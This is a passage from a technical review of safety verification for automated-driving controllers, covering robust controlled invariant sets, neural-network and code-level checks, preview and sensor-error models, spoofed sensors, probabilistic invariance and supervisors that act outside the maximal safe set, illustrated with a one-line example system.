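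Verifiers usually express bounds as linear formulas in the inputs, which are tighter than numeric bounds alone and require fewer splits. Each neuron whose sign the bounds don't determine can still double the number of cases. Once a case fixes every neuron as on or off, the network is a linear formula in that case, and linear programming can check it exactly.

### What each answer means

If the verifier rules out every case, it has proved that the modelled system stays in C forever from any state in C. The proof holds for the assumed dynamics and disturbance bound. It may also assume exact arithmetic, although the car's computer rounds its results. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) studies guarantees for neural controllers that run with finite precision. In the one-line system, rounding −1 to −0.999 at x = 0.7 lets the state leave the maximal RCIS.

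A counterexample consists of a state, the network's output there and a disturbance that takes the next state outside C. An engineer can confirm it with one line of arithmetic. For the clipped rule u = −1.2x, which failed earlier, x = 0.7 with d = 0.3 is a counterexample because the next state is 1.4 − 0.84 + 0.3 = 0.86, which is outside C.

The state 0.86 is well within the limit of 2, so reaching it is not a crash. But it is outside the maximal RCIS, so some sequence of disturbances can force a crash later, whatever the controller does. Leaving a smaller RCIS may be harmless, as it was in the step from 0.3 to 0.45. The network may also never reach the state in the counterexample from the starting states that matter.

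A timeout gives no information about safety, and it may depend more on the tool than on the network.

### Drawing tests from the edge of the set

In the earliest of these driving studies, in 2018, Chou and colleagues used invariant sets to choose test cases, without a verifier. They proposed starting simulations on the boundary of a large controlled invariant set, where a good controller can succeed but has little room for error. The method needs a full or simplified model of the car, but no access to the controller's internal workings.

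For the one-line system, the boundary states of the maximal RCIS are 0.7 and −0.7. Starting from 0.7 with a constant disturbance of 0.3, the clipped rule u = −1.2x produces the states 0.86, 1.02, 1.34, 1.98 and 3.26, so the state leaves the set at the first step.

A tester also has to choose disturbances. Chou and colleagues use the *dual game*, in which the disturbance is chosen to force a violation. From some states, a disturbance strategy can force a violation against every controller, and solving the game gives the disturbances to apply. From other states, including those in the maximal RCIS, no disturbance strategy works against every controller, but one may still work against the controller under test. For these states, they use optimization to search for harmful disturbances.

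They applied the method to cruise control and lane keeping with proportional, proportional-integral and model predictive controllers, and to an open-source driving package. The method produced failures that the invariant set shows to be avoidable, and the same set can then supervise the controller that failed. However, a controller that passes every sampled test may still fail from a state between the samples.

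*Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) applies this kind of search to a network that steers a car around an obstacle using low-resolution images. The network learns to copy a model predictive controller, and small bounded disturbances act on the car. In a typical run with random disturbances, the car avoids the obstacle.

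The search finds a collision near the middle of the road. In the demonstrations, the vehicle passes the obstacle on the right from some positions and on the left from others, and the network interpolates between the two choices. Where they meet, the network steers too weakly in either direction to avoid the obstacle. This region is narrow, so random tests can miss it, and more demonstrations of the same kind may only shrink it. The failure resembles the gap in a continuous pursuit strategy that Cardaliaguet described.

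In another example from the paper, two cars are the same distance from a crossing and moving at the same speed. Sensing errors make each controller act as though its car has priority, and the cars collide. An invariant set that assumes exact state measurements would not reveal this fault, because each controller acts correctly on the measurement it receives.

### Checking the code of a cruise controller

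Nenchev developed a check for the actual controller program, not just a mathematical description of it. A 2024 version covered adaptive cruise control, and Nenchev and colleagues extended it to lane keeping in 2025. The cruise model has three state variables: the car's speed v, the speed of the car in front, w, and the gap h. With a time step of 0.2 seconds, the equations are

next v = v + 0.2a

next w = w + 0.2b

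next h = h + 0.2(w − v) + 0.02(b − a).

The controller sets the car's acceleration a, between −4 and 2 m/s². The front car's acceleration b is the disturbance, between −2 and 1 m/s². The gap h must stay between 5 and 200 m, and the *time headway* h/v, the time the car needs to cover the gap at its current speed v, must be at least 0.8 seconds.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, 24 m apart, so the time headway is 0.8 seconds. If the front car brakes at 2 m/s² and the rear car accelerates at a m/s², then after one 0.2-second step the gap is 23.96 − 0.02a metres and the rear car's speed is 30 + 0.2a m/s. The headway stays at or above 0.8 seconds only if a is at most about −0.22, so a controller that outputs zero acceleration breaks the limit in one step.

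The front car's speed must also stay between 1 and 130 km/h, but the controller cannot affect it. If the front car could accelerate at 1 m/s² in every state, it would exceed 130 km/h within 36 seconds and no RCIS would exist. The model must therefore exclude accelerations that take the front car outside its speed range.

Steering and speed also affect each other, because tires can provide only a limited sideways force. In a bend of curvature κ, the speed must not exceed √(0.8 × 9.81/κ) m/s. This limit is about 130 km/h for a curvature of 0.006 per metre (a radius of 167 m) and about 26 km/h for 0.15 per metre, the tightest bend in the study.

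Nenchev and colleagues therefore compute separate sets for different conditions. For cruise control, ten sets cover the range of curvatures. Each has 79 to 546 inequalities and took 0.2 to 6 minutes to compute. For lane keeping, thirteen sets cover the range of speeds. Each has 8 to 74 inequalities and took about 30 seconds.

A *bounded model checker* then examines the controller's C++ code. This type of program translates the code into a logical formula, following each loop up to a fixed number of repetitions, and searches for values that make a stated condition false. The check has four parts:

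1. Leave the state and the other parameters open, so that they can take any value within their bounds.
2. Keep only values for which the state is in the safe set.
3. Run the controller's code to obtain an input.
4. Test whether the next state is in the safe set.

The same search can reveal programming errors, such as arithmetic overflow or reading past the end of an array. The proportional-integral controller keeps a running total of past lane errors, so Nenchev and colleagues add that total as a state variable and recompute the sets.

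They checked seven controllers on a workstation with a limit of one hour for the model checker:

| Controller | Task | Lines of code | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Cruise | 10 | Counterexample | 3.0 min |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Cruise | 15 | Counterexample | 5.1 min |
| Model predictive | Cruise | 5,521 | Proof | 6.1 min |
| Neural network | Cruise | 1,672 | Counterexample | 21.4 min |
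| Proportional-integral | Lane keeping | 8 | Counterexample | 2.5 min |
| Stanley (geometric) | Lane keeping | 12 | Counterexample | 4.9 min |
| Model predictive | Lane keeping | 1,521 | Proof | 7.8 min |

Only the two model predictive controllers passed. Unlike the simpler rules, they use the same model and limits as the check. All the reported counterexamples show too little braking or steering, not programming errors. One counterexample led directly to a repair of the Stanley controller, which passes after its tuning parameter increases from 2 to 4.

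When the car's speed changes, the lane-keeping proof also requires the next state to be in the set for the next speed. The check compares both the present and next states with the set for the same speed, but the sets shrink as speed rises. If the car accelerates between steps, a state inside the set for the old speed may be outside the set for the new one.

The 2024 version also shows that whether a controller passes can depend on the choice of set. It computes a series of nested sets, the largest with more than twice the volume of the smallest. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car, passed on the smallest set and failed on the larger ones. The same thing happened to the rule with inputs clipped to 0.6 in the one-line system.

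The 2024 sets were also disturbance-collaborative, meaning that a state belonged to a set if some acceleration of the controlled car, together with some acceleration of the front car, kept the next state in the set. The 2025 paper instead describes its sets as robust to the front car's worst acceleration. A collaborative set may contain states from which no controller could cope with hard braking by the front car. Unless the check excludes those combinations of state and braking, a counterexample among them is not evidence against the controller.

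### A neural cruise controller in three steps

The neural network in the 2025 study has only 151 parameters. It takes the three state variables as inputs and has one hidden layer of 30 ReLU neurons and one output. Its training combined imitation of recorded driving with reinforcement learning that rewarded safety, efficiency and comfort.

The bounded model checker reached its one-hour limit on this network for every safe set. Nenchev and colleagues therefore divide the problem into three steps:

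1. Run the complete program, including the real network, from a few chosen states and check the next states with the model checker. They use two states, which took about 5 minutes each.
2. Replace the network with one that has only three hidden neurons and random parameters, then check the surrounding code, which loads and runs the network. This took 10.4 minutes. The small network does not have to drive safely.
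3. Give the real network and the inequalities of the safe set to Marabou, a neural network verifier. This took 1 minute and found a counterexample.

The network's small number of inputs helps explain Marabou's speed. Thirty neurons have more than a billion on-off combinations, but most cannot occur. With three inputs, each neuron switches between on and off along a plane, and 30 planes divide three-dimensional space into at most 4,526 regions. The network is linear in each region. Adding inputs or layers can steeply increase the number of regions.

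The decomposition relies on the replacement network running all the code that the real one needs. Step 2 could miss a fault that appears only with larger networks, such as an undersized memory buffer, and the two test states in step 1 may not reveal it either. In one of those states, both speeds and the gap are zero, which is outside the model's limits, so it tests the program more than the driving. Floating-point errors are another difficulty, which Nenchev and colleagues acknowledge.

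In the counterexample, the front car brakes sharply when the gap is already short. The network brakes at nearly full force, but not hard enough to keep the next state in the set. The one-line system has the same problem at x = 0.7, where anything less than full input fails. The network therefore cannot guarantee safety from that state, though it may still drive well in general.

The network may also have lacked an input it needed. Nenchev and colleagues assume one step of preview of the front car's acceleration. The model predictive controller receives this value, but the neural network does not. In the one-line system with disturbances of up to 0.6, only a controller that receives the current disturbance has a safe set. A network checked against a preview set therefore needs the preview as an input. Without it, the network may fail in states where retraining cannot help.

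None of the three lane-keeping controllers in the study was neural. The inequalities could be checked for a neural controller in the same way, but the study provides no evidence of how one would perform. The study also assumes perfect perception, so it covers the part of the software that turns a known position into a command, not a network that estimates the position from camera images.

### Fitting the set to the network

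If a network fails the check on one set, an engineer can look for another set on which it passes. No such set exists for the clipped rule u = −1.2x with disturbances of up to 0.3, but other networks may be safe on a set with a different shape.

*A mixed-integer framework for analyzing neural network-based controllers for piecewise affine systems* (2025) computes polytopes that contain every state the system can reach under the neural controller after a given number of steps, then uses them to construct robust positively invariant sets. The calculation uses a binary variable to represent whether each neuron is on or off. It covers bounded disturbances and systems whose dynamics switch between different linear formulas. The paper also gives conditions under which results for such a system also hold for a nonlinear system it approximates, with the approximation error treated as part of the disturbance.

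In continuous time the state can leave the set only through its boundary, so only boundary states need checking. In the continuous example, dx/dt = x + u + d with disturbances of up to 0.6, the interval from −0.4 to 0.4 has two boundary points. The controller u = −2.5x passes because the worst outward speed at x = 0.4 is 0.4 − 1 + 0.6 = 0. The controller u = −2x fails because that speed is 0.2.

With more state variables, the boundary contains infinitely many points. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) shows that checking a small number of them is enough when the system is linear, the set is a polytope and the controller is piecewise linear, as any ReLU network is. On each part of a face where the network follows a single linear formula, the outward speed is also linear, so it is largest at a corner of that part.

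Engineers can also train the network and find the set together. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) uses interval bounds and a network verifier during training to obtain a controller with a certified robust invariant polytope. The method represents the polytope as a single point in a larger system. In one dimension, the polytope is an interval, and the point consists of its two ends. If the worst-case speeds at that point move neither end outward, the whole interval is invariant. Because this condition involves only one point, training can adjust the network until the condition holds.

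A formal proof can also provide the safety condition without a grid or a list of polytopes. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) prove that a car in a single highway lane never hits the cars ahead or behind, for a trip of any length. The proof covers reaction times and braking forces that vary over time. It is a basis for supervising a network during driving or checking it beforehand. They also report counterexamples for a neural controller.

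### False alarms when the network has preview

A network that receives information about coming disturbances can fail the classical check but pass the right one, which accounts for that information. At x = 0.6 in the one-line system, with disturbances of magnitude up to 0.3, the classical check allows inputs from −1 to −0.8. If the network is given d = −0.3, the allowed range widens to −1 to −0.2.

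An output of −0.5 therefore violates the classical condition, but its real effect depends on d:

| Disturbance | Next state from x = 0.6 with u = −0.5 | Within −0.7 to 0.7? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.4 | yes |
| 0 | 0.7 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | no |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | no |

The engineer cannot tell from x and u alone whether the reported violation is real. It is a false alarm if the network outputs −0.5 only when d = −0.3. If the network also outputs −0.5 when d = 0.3, the violation is real, because further disturbances of 0.3 then take the state to 1.3, 1.9 and 3.1 even under full opposing input.

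With one step of preview, the check covers pairs (x, d) with |x + d/2| ≤ 0.85. The network N(x, d) passes if every such pair gives an allowed input and a next state between −0.7 and 0.7, since the state then remains safe whatever disturbance comes next. The condition on the next state is

−0.7 ≤ 2x + N(x, d) + d ≤ 0.7.

This is again a pair of linear inequalities, so the same verifier can check it. The network and the safe set have one more variable for every disturbance in the preview.

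The controller u = −(4/3)x − d, clipped to [−1, 1], passes this check. When the input is not clipped, the next state is 2x/3, which stays within 0.7 because every pair in the set has |x| ≤ 1. When the input is clipped at −1, the next state is 2x + d − 1, which is never negative and is at most 0.7 because 2x + d cannot exceed 1.7 in the set. The case of clipping at 1 follows by symmetry.

At x = 0.6, the controller outputs −0.5 for d = −0.3 and −1 for d = 0.3. The classical test raises a false alarm there for every negative disturbance. If x ranges evenly over the classical set and d over its allowed values, 24% of combinations raise an alarm, although the controller is safe in every one.

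A check with preview still catches real faults. A network that outputs −0.5 at x = 0.6 for every disturbance also fails this check, because d = 0.3 is a counterexample. But if the network receives two steps of preview, a check that uses only one step can raise false alarms. When the next two disturbances are both −0.3, an output of 0 at x = 0.6 is safe, but the one-step check rejects it because it requires an output of at most −0.2.

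A preview check can also pass outputs it should reject if the sensor is inaccurate. At x = 0.6 with a measured disturbance of 0, an output of −0.5 passes. If the actual disturbance is 0.05, the next state is 0.75, outside the classical set. Engineers therefore have to treat the measurement error as an additional, unmeasured disturbance.

### Preview and neural lane keeping

Nenchev and colleagues noted that most automated driving systems receive several steps of preview, and that engineers could add the previewed values to the state. A paper from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, where Nenchev works, applies this idea to neural controllers in model predictive control. According to its abstract, the controller's reference trajectory, which may come from sensors, serves as a preview of the disturbance. The check then consists of constraints on the network's inputs and outputs that a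 neural network verifier can test.

The abstract describes a "non-adversarial controlled invariant set" that reflects realistic operating conditions and includes the adversarial case. This could be a preview set or a disturbance-collaborative set, since both contain the classical set combined with every possible preview. The abstract does not specify which of these the paper uses, or whether it uses another construction.

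In an exact preview set, every combination of state and preview has at least one safe input, so any counterexample the verifier finds is a failure that a better controller could have avoided. A collaborative set doesn't guarantee a safe input. In the one-line system, the collaborative set runs from −1.3 to 1.3, but at x = 1.2 with d = 0.3, even full opposing input moves the state to 1.7, outside the set, so every network fails.

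In the lane-keeping case study, the verifier found counterexamples for all three neural controllers within minutes, even when a controller's nominal performance matched that of a model predictive baseline. A controller can perform well in ordinary operation and still have such a fault, as the clipped rule u = −1.2x did.

The abstract also states that preview reduces false alarms and that the method scales to networks of practical size, but it gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a network size. The most informative test of the false-alarm claim would check the same networks with and without preview, then replay each counterexample with the disturbances that the network had received. Counting alarms alone could be misleading, because checks on different sets cover different states.

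The paper presents the framework as a way to certify learned controllers, but all three results in its abstract are falsifications. The only network in the 2025 cruise-control study also failed. Together, the two studies support using invariant sets to find faults quickly before a car drives, but neither includes a neural driving controller that passed.

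## What the non-adversarial sets admit and exclude

A counterexample from a neural network check can mean that a crash is certain or only that a guarantee is lost, depending on which set the state has left. The table compares the classical, preview and disturbance-collaborative sets.

| | Classical set (maximal RCIS) | Preview set | Disturbance-collaborative set |
|---|---|---|---|
| States admitted | States from which a controller can guarantee the limits without knowing the disturbance | Combinations of state and preview from which a controller that knows the preview can guarantee them | States from which the system can stay within the limits if every disturbance helps |
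| Inputs admitted | Those that keep the next state in the set for every d in D | Those that keep the next combination in the set for every value that may join the preview | Those that keep the next state in the set for at least one d in D |
| What staying inside proves | With admitted inputs only, the limits hold forever for every disturbance in D | The same, provided that every preview is correct | Only that failure is not yet certain |
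| What leaving proves | Some later disturbances would force a failure | Some disturbances that agree with the preview would force a failure | Failure is certain, whatever the controller and the disturbance do |

### Proof and refutation

In the one-line system with |d| ≤ 0.3, the classical set ends at 0.7 and the collaborative set at 1.3. Under the clipped rule u = −1.2x, a disturbance of 0.3 takes the state from 0.7 to 0.86, outside the classical set. If the disturbance is zero from then on, the state returns to 0.72 and then 0.58, and no failure occurs. The control action at 0.7 was still a mistake, because full input would have guaranteed that the state stayed in the classical set under any allowed disturbance.

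A weaker controller that outputs −0.3 at x = 0.7 reaches 1.4 under the same disturbance. That is outside the collaborative set, so failure can be slowed but not prevented. Even with full opposing input and the most helpful disturbances, the state grows to 1.5, 1.7 and then 2.1.

Being inside the classical set is therefore strong evidence that a state is safe, but being outside it is only weak evidence of failure. An engineer certifying a controller needs this set, or an exact preview set if the preview is trustworthy. Being inside the collaborative set is only weak evidence of safety, but a trajectory that leaves it has certainly failed, so the set is useful for refuting a claim that a controller is safe.

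A search for counterexamples works best when it uses the collaborative set together with the classical or preview set. The tests should start in the classical set, or in the preview set if the network receives the preview, so that every failure is avoidable. The collaborative set then separates the counterexamples that end in certain failure from those that fail only under further unfavorable disturbances.

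### When the preview is wrong

With one step of preview, the set includes x = 1.0 only if the controller foresees d = −0.3. If the disturbance is actually 0.3, full opposing input takes the state to 1.3, the edge of the collaborative set. From there, the system avoids failure only if every later disturbance is −0.3. A single disturbance of −0.2 moves the state to 1.4, from which failure is certain.

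At x = 1.0 the controller had no better input available, so the false preview did not affect which input it should have chosen. At other states, such as x = 0.6, it does. There, a supervisor given a preview of −0.3 for the disturbance passes a controller output of −0.2. If the disturbance is actually 0.3, the next state is again 1.3. A classical supervisor would have replaced that output and kept the state at 0.7 or below.

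Longer previews carry the same risk over more steps. With two steps of preview, a supervisor may let the state rise from 0.5 to 1.0 because the preview predicts a helpful disturbance at the following step. If that prediction is wrong, the state is already outside the classical set by the time the error appears.

### Returning the error to the model

Liu points out that a preview from a perception system is likely to contain noise. His dissertation models each reading as one of several values that the true disturbance could produce. The controller must then choose an input that is safe for every disturbance consistent with the readings. The part of the disturbance that the readings don't determine acts as an unseen disturbance.

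Suppose the one-line system has one step of preview, and the sensor reads −0.3 with an error of at most 0.1. The true disturbance then lies between −0.3 and −0.2, since D excludes anything lower. The controller has to allow for −0.2, even though the disturbance may be −0.3.

| Largest sensor error | Largest safe x for a reading of −0.3 | Safe inputs at x = 0.6 for that reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −1 to −0.2 |
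| 0.1 | 0.95 | −1 to −0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | −1 to −0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | −1 to −0.8 |

With an error of up to 0.6, the reading rules out nothing in D, so the last row is the classical result. The preview becomes gradually less useful as the sensor error grows.

A cruder treatment shrinks the safe sets further. An engineer might add an independent error of 0.1 to the model while letting the readings range from −0.4 to 0.4. The model then allows a total disturbance of 0.5, although the real disturbance never exceeds 0.3. The interval that is safe for every reading shrinks from 0.7 to 0.5 on either side, and the largest safe x for a reading of −0.3 falls from 0.95 to 0.85.

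Where safety depends on preview, as it does with disturbances of up to 0.6, the safe set disappears suddenly as sensor error grows. With exact preview, the interval from −0.4 to 0.4 is safe, and it stays safe for sensor errors of up to 0.4. With any larger error, the uncertainty in the next state is wider than the interval, and no safe set exists.

With longer previews, a sensor usually measures each disturbance several times as it approaches. Liu's method combines these readings by keeping only the values consistent with all of them. If a distant reading of a bend is 0 with an error of up to 0.2, and a closer one is 0.25 with an error of up to 0.1, the true value lies between 0.15 and 0.2. If no value is consistent with both readings, at least one of the assumed error bounds is wrong.

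Liu proves that an ordinary RCIS calculation can give the maximal safe set for such a system if it is run on a larger system whose state includes the readings. With five steps of preview, the larger state holds 15 readings instead of five exact values: five readings of the nearest disturbance, four of the next, and so on. The larger system is also nonlinear. Liu's treatment is theoretical and includes no numerical test, so it is still unclear how much harder the calculation becomes in practice.

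### Errors in the measured state

The classical guarantee also depends on exact measurements of x. The clipped rule u = −1.5x passed the check on the maximal RCIS of the one-line system, but it can fail if the sensor reads 0.05 too low at every step, an error of 2.5% of the allowed offset. If the disturbance also stays at 0.3, the state goes from zero to 0.375, 0.563, 0.656 and then 0.703, which is outside the classical set. It passes the limit of 2 at the eleventh step.

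The stronger rule u = −2x still works with the same sensor error. The next state equals d minus twice the sensor error, so a state that starts within 0.4 of zero stays within 0.4 of zero. A controller that passes by a narrow margin with perfect sensing may therefore be a worse choice than one that gives up some comfort for a wider margin.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) explain why an engineer cannot simply add the sensor error to the disturbance in the continuous-time game. In the standard game, the controller can respond to the true state, and the structure of the game changes if the controller has only an estimate.

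They avoid the difficulty by fixing the controller first. The disturbance and the perception error are then the only free quantities, and the calculation can assume the worst case for both. For a simple rule, such as linear feedback, it can find the exact worst error. For a neural network, a verifier bounds the outputs the network could produce for any estimate within the error bound, and the calculation assumes the most harmful output in that range. The result is sound but can be conservative. Lin and colleagues note that an engineer can always choose an error bound large enough to cover everything the system meets in deployment, though this makes the result more conservative.

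### Falsified readings

An attacker who controls a sensor can make it report anything, whereas ordinary sensor noise has a bound that an engineer can try to measure. If the only source of preview is under attack, its readings don't rule out any disturbance, and the controller can rely only on the classical set. That is tolerable when the classical set is large. In the one-line system with disturbances of up to 0.6, however, the classical set is empty, so the controller has no safe set to fall back on. Adding a camera to justify tighter limits or a higher speed can therefore make safety depend on the camera's integrity.

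Research on falsified sensors mostly concerns measurements of the state, but the reasoning carries over to preview. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who knows the system, its state and its defences, and can set a fixed group of sensors to any values. The defender knows only how many sensors the attacker may control. For every group of sensors that could be the uncompromised ones, the defender computes the set of states consistent with their readings. The true state is in at least one of these sets, so the controller must pick one input that is safe for every state in all of them.

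If three exact sensors each report the coming disturbance and at most one is under attack, at least two will agree, and the value they agree on must be true. With only two sensors, reporting −0.3 and 0.3, either could be false. At x = 0.6, the input then has to be safe for both values, which limits it to between −1 and −0.8, the same range as if the car had no preview.

In the general case, the defender can determine the state uniquely if any group of sensors twice as large as the attacked one could be removed and the rest would still suffice. Tan and colleagues show that safety may still be possible when this condition fails. In their offline result, the attacker may confuse the controller about some features of the state, as long as these do not affect whether the system stays within its limits, now or later. For example, a car's controller could be unsure of the car's position along the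 road but not of its offset from the lane centre. The number of sensor groups to consider grows quickly, reaching 120 with ten sensors and three under attack.

Their model has no disturbance and no noise on the honest sensors. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) adds bounded noise, which turns each possible state into a small ball of possible states, and includes a drone experiment. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) derives similar bounds for nonlinear systems. Both apply the same worst-case logic to a larger set of possibilities.

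### Safety with a given probability

Another way to relax the classical definition is to accept a small chance of failure. Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, call a set invariant for N steps with probability q if, from every state in it, some control policy keeps the state in the set for all N steps with probability at least q. They also define a version for unlimited time. Unlike the classical definition, the probabilistic one can handle unbounded disturbances, such as normally distributed noise, but the designer has to know their probability distribution.

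The calculation works backward, like the iteration of the 1970s. Let Vₖ(x) be the greatest probability of staying in the set from step k to step N. It is 1 at step N for every state in the set and 0 outside it. Before that,

Vₖ(x) = maximum over u of the expected value of Vₖ₊₁(next x).

The algorithm discards the states where V₀ is below q. Shrinking the set lowers the probability for the remaining states, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until it discards nothing.

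In one of the paper's examples, a heating and cooling system has to keep a room between 23°C and 28°C for 50 minutes. From every temperature in that range, it can do so with a probability of at least 98%. If the room is still in range after 50 minutes, the same guarantee applies again, so the probability of staying in range for a day is at least 0.98²⁸·⁸, or about 56%.

The true figure for a day is probably much better, because most of the risk comes from starting at the edge, and a single probability for the whole set does not distinguish the edge from the middle. At 23°C, full heating raises the expected temperature to 24.2°C after one minute. That is 2.4 standard deviations above the limit, so the chance of falling below the limit in that first minute is about 0.8%. Starting in the middle of the range and aiming for 25.5°C leaves five standard deviations on either side, so the risk is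 less than one in a million per minute.

Small risks at each step add up over a long drive. If a controller acts ten times a second and has a failure risk of r at each step, given no earlier failure, the chance of a failure within an hour is 1 − (1 − r)³⁶⁰⁰⁰. For r = 0.0001, this is 97%. For r = 0.000001, it is 3.5%, and keeping it to 1% requires r to be at most about one in 3.6 million. With normally distributed disturbances and a bounded region, the risk at each step never falls below some positive number, so the probability of staying inside forever is zero.

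Gao and colleagues connect the unlimited-time version to the classical theory by stating that a system can have a positive probability of staying in a set forever only if the set contains an RCIS. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid drifts sideways in 20% of its forward moves. It can avoid obstacles forever with 90% probability because it can reach a cell where it stops for good.

The theorem holds for finitely many states, but in general it needs a further condition. For example, a system might move through states 1, 2, 3 and so on, failing at state k with probability 1/2ᵏ. Starting from state 1, it has about a 29% chance of never failing, yet no set of these states is free of risk. This is possible because the risk shrinks fast enough for its total to stay finite, which cannot be assumed for a car on ordinary roads.

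The same link gives a quick way to enlarge a classical set. Gao and colleagues compute the RCIS for bounded disturbances, then add every state from which one step reaches it with the required probability. If the disturbance in the one-line system is spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3, requiring a probability of 80% extends the set from [−0.7, 0.7] to [−0.76, 0.76]. The enlarged set is not the largest possible, because a state that misses the RCIS at the first step may still reach it later.

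### Control outside the maximal RCIS

A classical supervisor has no safe input to apply once the state is outside the maximal RCIS. An unexpected gust, a sensor error or a bad starting position can put it there, but many such states are recoverable if the disturbances are not the worst possible. For these states, Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a supervisor in *Opportunistic Safety Outside the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set* that looks for the input that tolerates as much of D as possible.

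The method splits the disturbance into an adversarial part, drawn from D scaled by α, and a collaborative part, drawn from D scaled by 1 − α. It treats the collaborative part as a second input. Each α between 0 and 1 then has its own maximal RCIS, ranging from the disturbance-collaborative set at α = 0 to the classical set at α = 1. The supervisor finds the largest α whose set contains the current state and applies an input that is safe for that α.

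For the one-line system with |d| ≤ 0.3, the half-width of the set is 1.3 − 0.6α, so the state x = 1.0 is on the boundary of the set for α = 0.5. From there, full opposing input keeps the state from rising as long as the disturbance stays between −0.3 and 0. If the disturbance is −0.1 for one step and zero afterwards, the state goes to 0.9, then 0.8, then 0.6, which is back inside the classical set.

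The method can also produce a nonempty set when the classical set is empty. With disturbances of up to 0.6, the largest workable α is 8/9, which gives the interval from −0.53 to 0.53. At each state in this interval, the supervisor tolerates a range of disturbances covering 8/9 of D, but which part of D it cannot tolerate depends on the state.

In one dimension, the best choice outside the classical set is full opposing input. With position, heading and turning rate to balance, the right correction is much less obvious, so the calculation is more useful. It adds only one state variable, α, and inputs for the helpful part of the disturbance. According to the paper, computing time during operation should be about the same as for a classical supervisor.

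Liu and colleagues tested the method on car following and lane keeping. In the car-following test, they drew 10,000 starting states outside the maximal RCIS, in ten groups by α, and ran each for 500 steps with random accelerations of the front car. In every group, their supervisor kept more runs within the limits than a classical supervisor or an earlier extension of one. When the front car's accelerations were up to 5% larger than the design had assumed, only their supervisor had any runs that lasted all 500 steps.

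The lane-keeping design assumed a curvature term of at most 0.08 radians per second. Even when bends exceeded this limit by 50%, the new supervisor performed better than the classical supervisor did on bends within it.

These comparisons favor the new method in two ways. When the classical supervisor had no safe input, the simulation returned control to the original controller, so the test largely compares a correction with no correction. The disturbances were also random, and random disturbances often push the state back towards safety. All the simulated runs started outside the maximal RCIS, so they do not measure how often a supervised car would reach such states.

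The drone test started inside it. A Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, had to follow 24 waypoints arranged in the shape of an M, some of them outside the allowed area. With normal sensing, both supervisors kept the drone inside the allowed area. With noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to the measured state, the drone left the area under the classical supervisor but stayed inside under the new one. The paper shows one flight for each case, which is enough to demonstrate the mechanism but too few to estimate a failure rate.

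### Too small to use, or too weak when needed

Worst-case sets can exclude systems that work well. For example, if the disturbances in the one-line system are independent across steps and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, a bound of four standard deviations, 0.6, leaves the classical set empty. Yet if the state starts at zero and the controller applies u = −2x, clipped to [−1, 1], the risk of failure is less than one in 50 million per step. The state escapes only if a run of disturbances d₁, d₂, d₃, … makes the sum d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/4 + … exceed 1 in either direction, and the standard deviation of this sum is at most 0.173.

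A designer who insisted on the four-deviation bound would reject this system, buy a stronger actuator or slow the machine down to guard against sequences that would almost never occur.

Suppose instead that the disturbance is the curvature of a long bend, so it keeps the same value for many steps, and that its values across bends follow the same normal distribution as before. The controller now fails on any sufficiently long bend with a disturbance above 0.5 in magnitude, because each step moves the state further out. This happens on about one bend in 1,200. The chance of a large disturbance at any given step is the same as before, and the only change is that disturbances are no longer independent between steps.

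Data from ordinary driving can easily miss this because most bends are gentle, so a bound fitted to them looks generous. If the designer lowers the bound to 0.45, or three standard deviations, the classical set runs from −0.55 to 0.55 and a supervisor can enforce it. On a long bend with a disturbance of 0.55, the supervisor applies full opposing input from the edge of that set, and the state still goes to 0.65, 0.85, 1.25 and 2.05. The supervisor therefore cannot keep the state in the set on the kind of bend that makes a supervisor necessary.

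Each relaxation therefore needs different evidence. A preview set needs a bound on the sensor's error and protection against tampering. A probabilistic set needs the joint behaviour of disturbances over many steps, which takes far more data to estimate than their typical size. The opportunistic supervisor needs neither, but outside the classical set it can guarantee safety only against part of D. It combines well with a classical supervisor because it gives the same guarantee inside the maximal RCIS, and the designer does not have to weaken the disturbance bound to get a response outside it.

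If the classical set is empty or very small, a designer can also change the operating conditions. In lane keeping, slowing from 30 to 20 m/s cuts the curvature term by a third on the same bend. The trip takes longer, but the guarantee still covers the sharpest bend in the design.
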